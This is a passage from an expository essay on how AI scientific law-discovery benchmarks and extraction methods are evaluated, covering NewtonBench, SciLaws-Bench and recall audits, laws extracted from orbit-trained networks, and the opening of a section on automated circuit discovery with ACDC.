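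The models also have to collect their own data, in up to ten rounds of simulated experiments with up to 20 input settings per round. Each of the 108 altered laws has three versions of the experiment, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest version, the simulation returns the output of the hidden law directly. In the other two, the law is one step in a longer calculation. To find an altered law for the speed of sound, for example, a model chooses a gas, its temperature and the distance to a wall, and receives only the time an echo takes to return. The prompt describes how that time depends on distance and speed, so the model can work out the speed.

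Zheng and colleagues ran 11 language models four times each. GPT-5 did best, finding the right form of the law in 75.9% of tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.4%. The three models that do not reason at length before answering all scored below 10%. The table shows how results for four of the models changed with the size of the alteration.

| Model | Direct: small | Direct: medium | Direct: large | Complex: small | Complex: medium | Complex: large |
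|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 90% | 88% | 73% | 63% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 87% | 69% | 63% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 73% | 37% | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 4% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

"Direct" means that the model could measure the law's output itself, and "complex" refers to the longest calculations.

GPT-4.1 scored only 17% on the laws with the smallest alterations, though it solved 35% of the LSR-Transform problems without data. Much of its trouble was with arithmetic, since its score rose to 52% when it could run computer code. Adding measurement noise at a level of just 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16%.

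NewtonBench identifies the law's variables for the model at the start, whereas researchers often have to work out which variables matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) makes this criticism of recent interactive physics benchmarks in general. The difference matters because irrelevant variables made PySR and AI Feynman perform much worse.

### Does a lower score reveal inflation?

Disguising a law usually changes its difficulty as well as its familiarity, so the drop in score from familiar to disguised laws usually can't be taken as the amount by which recitation inflated the original score.

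Shojaee and colleagues tried to prevent this by controlling the length of the formulas. Solving the 100 Feynman equations for other variables gave 471 candidates. They dropped 53 that their algebra software could not solve and 307 that were too long compared with the originals, which left 111. Among formulas of similar length, even the shortest, average scores were still considerably lower on LSR-Transform than on the originals, so length cannot explain the whole gap.

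But two formulas of the same length can differ in difficulty, and rewriting also changes the data. In the original tables, the inputs varied independently. When the oscillator's energy becomes an input, it tends to be high when the amplitude or the driving frequency is high, so their separate effects are harder to distinguish. This would make the problem harder even for a program with no memory of physics. Running PySR alone on both sets would estimate how much harder the rewritten problems are, but the main comparison in LLM-SRBench includes only methods that use a language model.

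Ling and colleagues tested one method on both sets with the same scoring, which is rarely done. Their method, which uses a language model to guide PySR, fitted 97% of the original Feynman problems to within 10%, against 80.2% of the rewritten ones. The 17-point difference could overstate the effect of recitation if the rewritten problems are harder. It could also understate the effect, since a language model can still work out many of the rewritten formulas from memory.

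Their noise test suggests that the method does not simply recite formulas. Adding noise of 0.001 to the data lowered its score on the original problems from 97% to 79%, about the same drop as rewriting caused, and noise of 0.05 lowered it to 37%. A method that only recited formulas would be much less sensitive to noise.

NewtonBench has the same problem to a greater degree. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a larger alteration makes a law both less familiar and more complex, and their rules required alterations to add complexity. They also ran PySR on the altered laws. For the speed of sound, its recovery rate was 83% on small alterations, 25% on medium ones and zero on large ones. PySR had no prior knowledge of the textbook law, so this decline must come from difficulty. This result covers only one law, but the decline is steeper than for any of the language models in the table.

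GPT-5's results support the same conclusion. It found 88% of the most heavily altered laws when it could measure their output directly, but 40% of the same laws in the complex experiments. The laws were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the difference comes from the experiments. NewtonBench also has no scores for the 12 original laws, so nobody can calculate a drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar laws.

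Knowing the textbook law can hurt a model's performance on an altered version. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that could not find a formula to match its measurements of an altered law of heat transfer, so it submitted the textbook law. With an unknown law, there might be no well-known wrong answer to submit. Scores on original laws are therefore likely to overestimate performance on new laws, while scores on altered laws may underestimate it.

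### Removing the problems a model can already solve

Shojaee and colleagues also removed rewritten problems that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without data, which makes sense if the aim is to exclude recitation. However, a model can sometimes guess a formula because it is simple or because the units leave few possibilities, and that ability would also help with new laws. Removing such problems can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as leaving out patients with obvious diagnoses does for a medical test.

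A score of 31.5% on 111 problems means 35 correct answers. If the filter had removed another 28 problems, all of which the method would have solved, the score on the full set would have been 63 out of 139, or 45%.

The figure of 28 is invented, because the paper does not report how many problems this filter removed. Subtracting 53 and 307 from the paper's 471 candidates already leaves 111, so the filter either removed very few problems or removed some that are included in the 307. Its effect on the score may therefore be small. The filter also missed some problems, since the same model later solved 3.6% of the remaining ones without data.

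Which problems such a filter removes also depends on the model used. Removing those that GPT-4.1 can solve without data would take out another 39 of the 111. The benchmark would then be harder for every method, including PySR if the removed formulas are simpler than the rest, even though the methods had not changed.

A cleaner way to measure the effect of prior knowledge is to keep the law and the data fixed and vary only what the model learns from the prompt. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a set of simulated physics problems that allows this. But hiding what the variables mean removes legitimate clues, such as their units, as well as the chance to recite the law. Another approach is to sort published formulas by how well models recall them.

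Tests that use altered laws can also include unaltered ones. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) places models in 14 simulated rooms that each break one law of ordinary physics, and in one room that breaks none. The ordinary room is a negative control, where a model should report nothing unusual even if it has come to expect strange physics.

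## Formulas from current research, sorted by how well models remember them

LLM-SRBench and NewtonBench rewrite textbook laws, which makes them harder to recite but usually also harder to find. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) left published formulas unchanged. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, has 118 problems from active research in six disciplines. They tested whether language models could write down each formula before seeing any data, then compared results on remembered and unremembered problems. This is the closest that law discovery has come to the urine dipstick study, which reported accuracy separately for patients with obvious and vague symptoms.

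### Two versions of every problem

The problems come from 381 papers, which together provide 291 formulas and about 8 million measurements. Each problem has one version with real data and one with a simulator.

In the real-data version, the model receives a fixed set of measurements and proposes a formula, which is then tested on measurements the model has not seen. These often come from different conditions. In a problem about how crystals bend light of different wavelengths, for example, the model works with 11 materials and its formula is tested on three others. The published formula is a baseline to beat here, not the right answer. For most of the error measures, the score is

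score = 1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula)

with negative scores raised to zero. A tie with the published formula scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. Huang and colleagues count the published formula as beaten when the score exceeds 0.52, which requires an error more than 4% lower.

In the simulator version, the correct answer is a hidden law that has not been published. To create it, AI agents propose additions to a published formula, such as an extra term for how earthquake shaking weakens with distance, and a judge picks one that is simple and physically plausible. Huang and colleagues then fit the law's coefficients to the real data and add noise modelled on the real scatter. The model being tested starts with no data and can run up to ten rounds of experiments. Its answer is scored only on its form, with 0.5 for recovering the published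 part, 0.75 for also finding most of the new terms, and 1 for the full law.

Reciting the textbook law gives a wrong answer in NewtonBench but half of the right answer in this simulator. The scoring here therefore separates the part a model could have remembered from the part it must have worked out.

Huang and colleagues tested fourteen models, from the old GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Each could run Python code and had up to 30 turns per problem.

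### Measuring what a model remembers

For the cold-recall audit, each model received the names, symbols, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the variables, but no measurements and no text from the paper. It then tried five times to write the standard formula. Huang and colleagues counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the same form as the best published one. Coefficients could differ, but the exponents, variables and number of terms had to match.

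All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, only some did in 61, and none did in 46. Those 11 include the Beer–Lambert law for how a solution absorbs light, the Gutenberg–Richter law for how often earthquakes of each size occur, and the relation between an animal's size and its metabolic rate. GPT-4o-mini recalled the fewest formulas (15%) and Claude Opus 5.5 the most (44%). GPT-6 recalled 34%.

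Huang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models the same audit on both sets. On average, the models recalled 58.8% of the Feynman equations and 28.3% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench. GPT-6 recalled 76.0% and 33.9%. Suppose a method built on GPT-6 gave the published formula for 90% of each set and could recite every formula GPT-6 recalls. Of the formulas GPT-6 does not recall, the method would then have found 85% from data in SciLaws-Bench, but only 58% in the Feynman set.

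"Unremembered" is too strong a word for the 46 problems, though. If several standard formulas exist, the audit's prompt required the model to "write the most commonly cited one". A model that could produce the right formula would therefore fail if it ranked another as more common.

This seems to have happened with one of the 46, which concerns how much carbon dioxide a porous material takes up at a given pressure. In its first piece of code for the real-data version, GPT-5.5 wrote out and fitted four standard adsorption formulas, named after Langmuir, Freundlich, Sips and Tóth. It eventually submitted Tóth's, which narrowly beat the baseline with a score of 0.53. GPT-5.5 used the data to choose among formulas it remembered rather than inventing one. Good scientists often do the same, but one would not expect this approach to work on a problem labelled as beyond the models' memory.

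The audit may also have tested the wrong formula in some problems. It used the published formula that predicts best, whereas the simulator builds on the one whose errors show the least systematic pattern. With about 2.5 published formulas per problem, these may differ. When Huang and colleagues accepted any published formula that fitted the data well, average recall rose by only about half a percentage point. That is reassuring, but the simulator's starting formula did not have to fit that well, so this check may have missed it.

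The groups also depend on which models are tested. An earlier version of the paper, with nine models, had 14 problems that every model recalled and 56 that none did.

### Where memory helps

The table gives averages over the fourteen models for the two extreme groups.

| | 11 problems recalled by every model | 46 problems recalled by none |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: published part recovered | 92% | 61% |
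| Simulator: full hidden law recovered | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Real data: published formula beaten | 12% | 36% |

The recovery of published formulas shows a large spectrum effect. The recovery rate is 31 percentage points higher in the remembered group, and the odds of recovery are about seven times as high, close to the odds ratio of nine for the dipstick.

Memory is probably not the only cause. Huang and colleagues sorted the problems by recall alone, so the groups can differ in other ways. Famous formulas tend to be short, which also makes them easier to find. Average recall also differs by discipline, from 44.5% in ecology and hydrology to 21.1% in materials and engineering. Huang and colleagues chose not to run PySR or similar programs, which could have helped separate difficulty from memory.

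Models recovered full laws at nearly the same rate across the groups. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that memory supplies the published form and doesn't help with the rest. I expect this is roughly right, but the evidence is weaker than the matching percentages suggest.

The remembered group has only 11 problems, so each accounts for 9% of the result, and one unusually easy or hard problem could move the figure by several points.

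A model cannot recover the full law without the published part. Among attempts that recovered the published part, about 14% also recovered the full law in the remembered group, compared with about 20% in the unremembered group, a difference that the equal percentages obscure. Models that recognise a famous formula may stop searching too soon, or additions to it may be harder to detect because it already fits so well.

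The Beer–Lambert problem shows how this happens. The textbook law is

A = εcl

where A is the absorbance, c the concentration of the dissolved substance, l the distance the light travels through the solution, and ε a constant for the substance. The hidden law adds a deviation term, ε_dev × cᵖ, so that absorbance is no longer strictly proportional to concentration. All fourteen models recovered the textbook part and none recovered the full law. In the nine-model version of the paper, the weaker models left the extra term out, and the stronger ones included it but fixed the exponent at 2.

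Fixing the exponent at 2 is only slightly wrong. If p were 1.8, doubling the concentration would multiply the extra term by about 3.5 instead of 4, and noise could easily hide the difference. But a rediscovery test that used only the textbook law would have given all fourteen models full marks, including those that detected no deviation.

GPT-6 did far better than the average, recovering the full law in 42% of all problems and 39% of the 46 unremembered ones, which implies about 44% in the other 72. GPT-5.5 recalls about as many formulas as GPT-6 (34.7% against 33.9%) but recovered the full law in only 21% of problems, so the improvement can't come from remembering more formulas. This is better evidence than the flat averages that recovering new structure is a separate ability from recall, because it compares two models on the same problems.

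### Why models beat obscure formulas more often

On real data the pattern is reversed. Models beat the published formula on 12% of remembered problems and 36% of unremembered ones. Taken at face value, this would mean that testing on famous problems understates models' ability.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that remembers a formula tends to submit it and tie, while a model that doesn't has to build one from the data. Some individual cases fit this explanation. GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and scored exactly 0.50. On a problem about the efficiency of industrial chillers, where it did not remember the formula, it fitted a new one and scored 0.81.

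A weaker baseline would produce the same pattern even if the models behaved no differently. Suppose that measurement noise causes an error of 1.00, so no formula can do better. A famous law, refined over decades, might have an error of 1.02, and an obscure one 1.30. A model that reaches 1.10 on both problems scores 0.46 against the famous law and 0.58 against the obscure one, so it loses to the first and beats the second with equally good formulas. Even a perfect formula would score only 0.51 against the famous law, which is too low to count as a win.

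These numbers are invented, but the way the benchmark's topics were chosen makes the explanation more likely, since Huang and colleagues gave priority to topics where the published laws leave room for improvement. In the nine-model version, the average score on real data was nearly the same in every recall group, even though the share of wins differed greatly. The 61 problems that only some models recall would allow a fairer test. If models that remember a formula beat it less often than models that don't, on the same problem, the baseline cannot be the reason.

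The reversal does not contradict the simulator results, because beating a formula is different from recovering one. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciGame* that the two versions of SciLaws-Bench also differ in how models get their data and how answers are scored, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### A better fit is rarely a better law

A win on real data is also weak evidence that a formula is scientifically sound. For each problem, Huang and colleagues drew up a checklist from the source papers, with items such as whether the output stays positive or rises with a certain input. A formula's validity score is the share of items it satisfies, or zero if the code contains a lookup table or too many fitted constants.

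They then checked, for every pair of answers to the same problem that differed in fit, whether the better-fitting answer was also more valid. The two rankings agreed in only 53.6% of 9,279 pairs, when chance would give 50%. Ties in validity count as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50%. If half the pairs were ties, for example, the rankings would agree in about 57% of the rest, which is still poor. Agreement was higher when the difference in fit was large. In the nine-model version, it rose from 55% to about 70% among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

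Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit on a problem about how gold absorbs neutrons. Its formula included a second absorption peak that is not in the data. The formula met two of the five validity criteria and failed the check for excessive constants.

The opposite happened on a problem about the distribution of charge in the proton. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. The 37 measurements available to the models stopped at a squared momentum transfer of 1.83, while the test ran from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini tried several plausible formulas, which all fitted these data about equally well, but their predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02 at the far end of the test range. The data were too limited to single out one formula, so choosing well was partly luck.

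Models also choose badly when better options are available. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini generate 20 formulas for each problem and then pick the best formula from each group of five. In 60% of the groups, another formula was at least as good as the winner on both fit and validity and better on one of them. A preference for fit over validity, or the reverse, cannot explain those choices.

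### Which problems got in, and who marked the answers

Huang and colleagues kept a problem only if it had enough public data and an established closed-form law, one that can be written as an ordinary formula. At least one published formula also had to beat a naive prediction. These requirements are sensible for a benchmark, but they exclude questions where no compact law exists or where the data are too poor to reveal one. SciLaws-Bench can therefore estimate something like sensitivity but not specificity, as with a medical study that enrols only patients already known to have the disease.

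Huang and colleagues also reduced the simulator's noise where the real scatter was large, aiming for the hidden law to account for at least 90% of the variation in the measurements. This keeps the task solvable within the experimental budget. It also removes many borderline cases, as Einhauser and colleagues did deliberately with their Covid samples. Recovery rates on data with the original scatter would therefore probably be lower.

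Language models did most of the marking, with GPT-4.1 judging recall and GPT-5.4-mini judging validity and the recovery of hidden laws. Five researchers with scientific training marked a sample of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts. The model judges matched the experts' combined verdict on 89% of recall decisions, 92% of validity items and 67% of the five-level scores for hidden laws. After adjusting for chance and for how far apart the scores were, the model judges agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other.

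The 67% matters most for the central result. Nearly all the disagreements were by a single level, but a single level separates recovering most of the added terms from recovering the full law, so the figures of 12 to 13% could be noticeably too high or too low. The gap between 92% and 61% is less sensitive to such errors, because they would have to cross a different boundary, and much more often in one group than in the other. The experts also checked answers from only nine models, apparently those in the earlier version of the paper, which did not include GPT-6.

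### Evidence from newer models

No later run of SciLaws-Bench seems to have appeared, but three other benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 have tested recent models on unfamiliar laws.

SciGame uses publication dates to guard against recitation. Zhao and colleagues compared 20 classical relations with 24 from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model received the results of four preset experiments and had to give the exact formula. Nine models averaged a success rate of 58.6% on the classical relations and 21.3% on the new ones.

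This 37-point gap is close to the 31-point gap in SciLaws-Bench, although here too the new relations may be more complicated. Four experiments are also very few, so prior knowledge must account for much of the success on the classical relations. When Zhao and colleagues altered the relations, success on the classical ones fell to zero for every model, and success on the new ones fell to 8.9%. Familiar laws apparently misled the models more than unfamiliar ones, as in NewtonBench. Letting GPT-6 Astra choose its own experiments raised its success on the altered new relations from 9.7% to 16.7%.

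GPT-6 Astra also scored 16.7% in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, which tests models in simulated rooms that each break a law of physics. A model succeeds only if it identifies the altered law and supports its answer with evidence from its own exploration. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of cases but never with adequate evidence, so its success rate was zero.

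*Unsatz* generates its systems at random, so models have no published formula to recall. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems (60%) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 (48%). Both rates are higher than GPT-6's 42% in SciLaws-Bench, but *Unsatz* scores predictions under new conditions and accepts any formula that predicts well enough. Of 230 successful answers, 224 had different terms from the true equations, and a judge looking for the exact hidden structure might have rejected many of them.

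The failures in *Unsatz* resemble those on real data in SciLaws-Bench. In 55% of failed attempts, the model had run enough experiments to identify the right equations but didn't think of them. When revising a formula, models favored changes that reduced the error on data they already had over changes that improved prediction.

*Unsatz* also measured how much it helps models to already know a relevant mechanism. Models that had correct equations for one system solved a related system in 15 of 42 attempts (36%), against 5 of 64 (8%) for models without them. Some of the models with equations had found them themselves, so they may have been stronger to begin with. But the two groups did about equally badly on a control system that lacked the shared mechanism (2 of 42 attempts and 1 of 64), so the help seems to come from the mechanism itself.

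## Laws read out of networks trained on planetary orbits

The methods described so far look for a formula directly in a table of data. Another approach is to train a neural network to predict how objects move, then look for the formula in what the network has learned. In 2022 this approach recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the motions of the Sun, planets and moons. In 2025 other researchers trained a different kind of network that predicted orbits almost perfectly, but the laws of gravitation they extracted from it were nonsense.

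### From a trained network to a formula

Symbolic regression struggles when many bodies act on each other at once. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, gave Eureqa raw data on six bodies that attract each other, and it returned a meaningless formula with a poor fit. They therefore trained a graph network first:

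1. For each pair of bodies, a small neural network takes properties such as mass and position and outputs a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The program adds up the messages that each body receives.
3. Another small network turns the sum into a prediction of the body's acceleration.
4. After training, symbolic regression looks for a formula that gives the message from the properties of the two bodies.

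Searching for each part's formula separately makes the search much smaller. If there are a billion candidate formulas for the message and a billion for the last step, a direct search has to test 10¹⁸ combinations, but two separate searches have to test only two billion formulas in total.

The training data contain accelerations but no forces, so it is not obvious that the messages will represent forces. Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument that they should. Ignore mass, and let φ be the function that turns summed messages into an acceleration. If the predictions are right for any number of bodies, then for messages e₁ and e₂ and the matching forces f₁ and f₂,

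φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

so φ must be linear. If the message also has exactly as many components as the force, φ can be inverted, and each component of the message is a fixed mixture of the force's components. A message with 100 components can also contain numbers that φ ignores, which makes the force harder to find.

Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated systems of four or eight particles with known forces, such as spring and electric forces. They trained the network in four ways and counted how often symbolic regression recovered the force law.

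| Training method | Limit on the message | Laws recovered | Prediction error, springs in 2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None (100 components) | 0 of 8 | 0.047 |
| Bottleneck | Two or three components, to match the dimensions of space | 8 of 8 | 0.046 |
| L1 | Penalty on large values | 6 of 8 | 0.045 |
| KL | Added noise and a penalty on information | 4 of 8 | 1.7 |

The recovery rate was 100% for one kind of network and zero for another that predicted about equally well, which is the largest possible spectrum effect. A user therefore cannot tell from a network's predictions whether extraction will work. Checking how many message components vary noticeably helps, and it requires no knowledge of the law. However, the L1 networks were meant to have compact messages, and extraction still failed on both of their electric-charge systems.

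In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to the solar system. They took the positions of 31 bodies at half-hour intervals from NASA's Horizons service and used 30 years of data for training and three for validation. They did not give the program the masses, so it had to estimate each body's mass relative to the Sun's.

Newton's law scored best among more than 100 million candidate formulas. The estimated masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after the researchers put the formula into the simulator and refitted the masses. The errors were largest for bodies that barely influence the others, such as small moons, which is a spectrum effect that the average doesn't show.

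### Why these were clear-cut cases

In both studies, the testers knew that a short law existed, and they chose a network whose structure suited it. A graph network computes something for each pair of bodies and adds up the results, which is also how gravity works. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws, so that the network divided each total force by a mass and made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. They acknowledge that the method needed these assumptions. This left the force's dependence on the masses and the distance to be found.

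The solar system data were also cleaner than direct observations would be. Horizons supplies positions that NASA calculates from a model fitted to observations, and that model already includes gravity.

Cranmer and colleagues simulated six kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions, but their 2020 recovery counts cover only eight of the twelve systems. The counts leave out the harder forces, springs with friction and a force that switches off at short range, although the paper does print one successful recovery of the latter.

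The recoveries are real, but Lemos and colleagues write that their result "serves as a validation that our method can discover unknown laws". This inference from clear-cut cases to all cases is the one that misled doctors about the CEA test. An unknown law may involve three bodies at once or have no short formula, and in either case the network's structure would be wrong for it.

### A network that gave five wrong laws

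*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its design does not explicitly represent forces or pairs of bodies. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained the transformer to predict the next position. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. For predictions 100 steps ahead, it was about 1,000 times smaller.

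The researchers then trained the network further, on examples of the force between a planet and its star. They ran PySR on its force predictions for new cases, with the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r as inputs. The correct answer is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². From five samples, PySR returned:

- F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))
- F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
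- F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

A simple comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data. PySR recovered Newton's law from this model's predictions in all five samples, so the search program and its settings could find the law.

This is a good check on the search but not on the whole procedure, because the comparison model received the masses directly, whereas the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so even a network that applied Newton's law perfectly could not infer that mass from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the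 motion. The extracted law was still wrong, so the missing masses are probably not the main reason.

### Whether the formulas show that the law is absent

If the transformer had not learned Newton's law, then the failure to extract it was the correct result. Vafa and colleagues found separate evidence that it had not. They trained copies of the network on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state and similar answers for systems in very different states. A network that relied on Newtonian mechanics should have done the opposite. This test doesn't use symbolic regression, but the tester must propose a theory to test against.

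PySR always returns its best formula, even when there is no law to find, so the user has to decide whether to believe it. Anyone who knows the right law can easily reject the formulas Vafa and colleagues obtained, and the formulas look absurd even to someone who doesn't know it. This is partly because Vafa and colleagues allowed sines, cosines and exponentials, whereas Lemos and colleagues allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. With only those four operations, PySR would still return a formula for a network that had learned no law, and that formula would probably look more plausible.

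Some wrong formulas do look respectable. For the bodies with similar masses, PySR returned

F ∝ m₁e^(−r)

which describes a force that fades exponentially with distance, as some real forces roughly do. In the 2020 study, Eureqa extracted 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz from a KL network trained on springs in three dimensions, where Δy and Δz are distances along two axes. That is the right form for a spring with a natural length of zero, but the simulated springs had a natural length of 1. A physicist who did not know how the data were made could easily have accepted it.

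A wrong formula also doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned the law. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without naming the quantity, and asked for the remaining values. PySR extracted wrong laws from the models' answers too. These models can state Newton's law of gravitation, so the result shows at most that they did not apply it to this task.

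The earlier studies by Cranmer, Lemos and their colleagues analysed a quantity inside the network that helped it predict motion, whereas Vafa and colleagues analysed a new output that they had trained the network to produce. Their result shows that the network did not adapt well to predicting forces, but it does not rule out that something inside the network corresponds to a force.

### Kepler's ellipses instead of Newton's forces

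Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins and had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used a linear method to predict each bin's position from the network's internal representation of it, and got an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They argue that a network that represents positions this inaccurately cannot calculate distances well enough to find the law of gravitation. This is plausible, but the network's predictions were extremely accurate, so it may store positions in a form that their linear method could not read.

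They then trained their own, simpler networks on exact coordinates and varied how many past positions each network could use. They looked in these networks for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse. A network that has the ellipse's dimensions and orientation can continue the curve without calculating the force.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
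|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a short memory calculates forces, as Newton did, while one with a long memory fits ellipses, as Kepler did. The long-memory networks also predicted orbits more accurately. If they are right, a failure to find Newton's law in a network can mean that the network learned another correct description.

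Liu and colleagues' experiment was easier than the original because every star had the same mass. They also looked for ellipses only in their own networks, so it is unclear whether the released transformer uses them. The table shows why a researcher needs to know the alternatives. On its own, an R² of 0.9 looks like a success, and a researcher who tested only for forces might have reported that the long-memory network had learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for.

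### Disagreement as a warning

The five formulas from the transformer had almost nothing in common, while the five from the comparison model were the same. A researcher could have noticed this difference without knowing Newton's law, so disagreement between samples looks like a useful warning.

Vafa and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that the network applies a different law to each sample, or "galaxy". But their appendix says that each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, so there is little reason to expect the network to treat them differently. A simpler and more likely explanation is that no short formula fitted the predictions well, and the search returned a different poor one each time. The warning is still valid, but it is about how poorly the formulas fit rather than about the network using several laws.

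If so, measuring the fit directly would be simpler. Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance, and as printed, none of those three can vary by more than a factor of 1.9, because the cosine of a number between −1 and 1 lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated planets' average distances from their stars ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000. Either the network's predictions were almost constant or these formulas described them badly. The paper does not report how well the formulas fitted.

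Networks can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, trained networks on physics problems from many random starting points. The networks tended to converge on one theory as the training data covered more systems, but sometimes split into groups. On textbook mechanics problems, they settled on either the Hamiltonian or the Lagrangian formulation, which are usually equivalent. It is therefore better to compare the formulas' predictions than their written form.

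Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because a network with a consistent error will yield the same wrong formula every time. Cranmer and colleagues faced this problem when they applied their method to a question with no known answer, how the density of matter around a clump of dark matter depends on neighbouring clumps. Their formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for one designed by hand. When they removed the densest fifth of the clumps and repeated the procedure, they got a formula of the same form. Its error on the removed clumps was 0.089, while the network's was 0.142.

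That is a stronger test than agreement between random samples, because the clumps left out of training differed from the ones used for it. Still, a formula that predicts well isn't necessarily a law.

Researchers can also check a formula against general scientific principles. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, warn of a "Pseudo-Equation Trap", in which a formula fits the data but violates basic science, and they write such principles into the search as automatic tests. A test based on Newton's third law would have ruled out m₁e^(−r), because swapping the two bodies changes the strength of the force. But when researchers build a principle into the network, as they did with the third law in the solar system study, it is no longer an independent check on the result.

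### Networks with no law to find

None of this gives the false positive rate of extraction. Estimating it would require negative controls, such as untrained networks or networks trained on motion that no force between pairs of bodies can explain. Neither Cranmer and colleagues nor Lemos and colleagues describe such controls, although some researchers who study language models use random networks as controls.

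The standard networks from 2020 come closest. From one of them, trained on particles whose attraction falls in proportion to distance, Eureqa extracted

(0.041 + m₂ × k) / r, where k is 0.021 if the other particle is higher up and 0.067 if it is not

The dependence on distance is right and the dependence on mass is nearly right, but the abrupt change with height is wrong. These networks are still not certain negatives, because they may contain the law in a form that the extraction missed. This would be the case if they predicted accelerations correctly for any number of particles, since passing a single message through the last step would then give the force. A negative control needs a network that predicts badly, or data that follow no law.

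The method's current version has mostly been tested in the same way. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) recovered all four force laws they tried, again using graph networks and forces between pairs. They no longer had to specify how many dimensions the force has, which removes one of the earlier hints.

They also tried a harder case, a network that had learned the chaotic Lorenz equations only approximately. The extracted equations differed from the true ones, partly because the network used its own coordinates and partly because it had not learned the motion exactly. Yet the extracted equations made better predictions than the network over 200 new trajectories. Lemos and colleagues also found that their formula for gravity predicted better than its network. A formula that outperforms its network cannot be an exact description of what the network learned. Some of the improvement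 comes from the search program favoring short formulas, which helps when the true law is short but could mislead when it is not.

People on both sides still support testing on known laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that if a model performs well where the truth is known, that would justify more faith in it where the truth is unknown. This is reasonable if the known cases include some where the right answer is that the network has learned no law.

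## Interpretability methods checked against circuits already known

A language model does thousands of tasks, whereas the orbit networks did only one. Researchers studying how a language model works therefore usually pick one task and look for its circuit, the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out that task. Programs now search for circuits automatically. Developers first tested these programs the way symbolic regression was tested, by checking whether they recovered known answers.

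### How ACDC finds a circuit

The transformers behind most language models consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks called MLPs, which process it. Each component can use the output of every earlier one, so even GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has about 32,000 connections between components.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). One of their examples is the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with 18 or a higher number. ACDC looks for the circuit as follows:

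1. A researcher supplies prompts that bring out the behaviour and matching prompts that do not. Here the matching prompts give the model no reason to avoid any two-digit ending.
2. ACDC starts at the network's output and works back towards the input. It takes one connection at a time and replaces the signal on it with the signal from a matching prompt.
3. If the network's predictions get worse by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it keeps the connection.
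4. The connections left at the end are the circuit.

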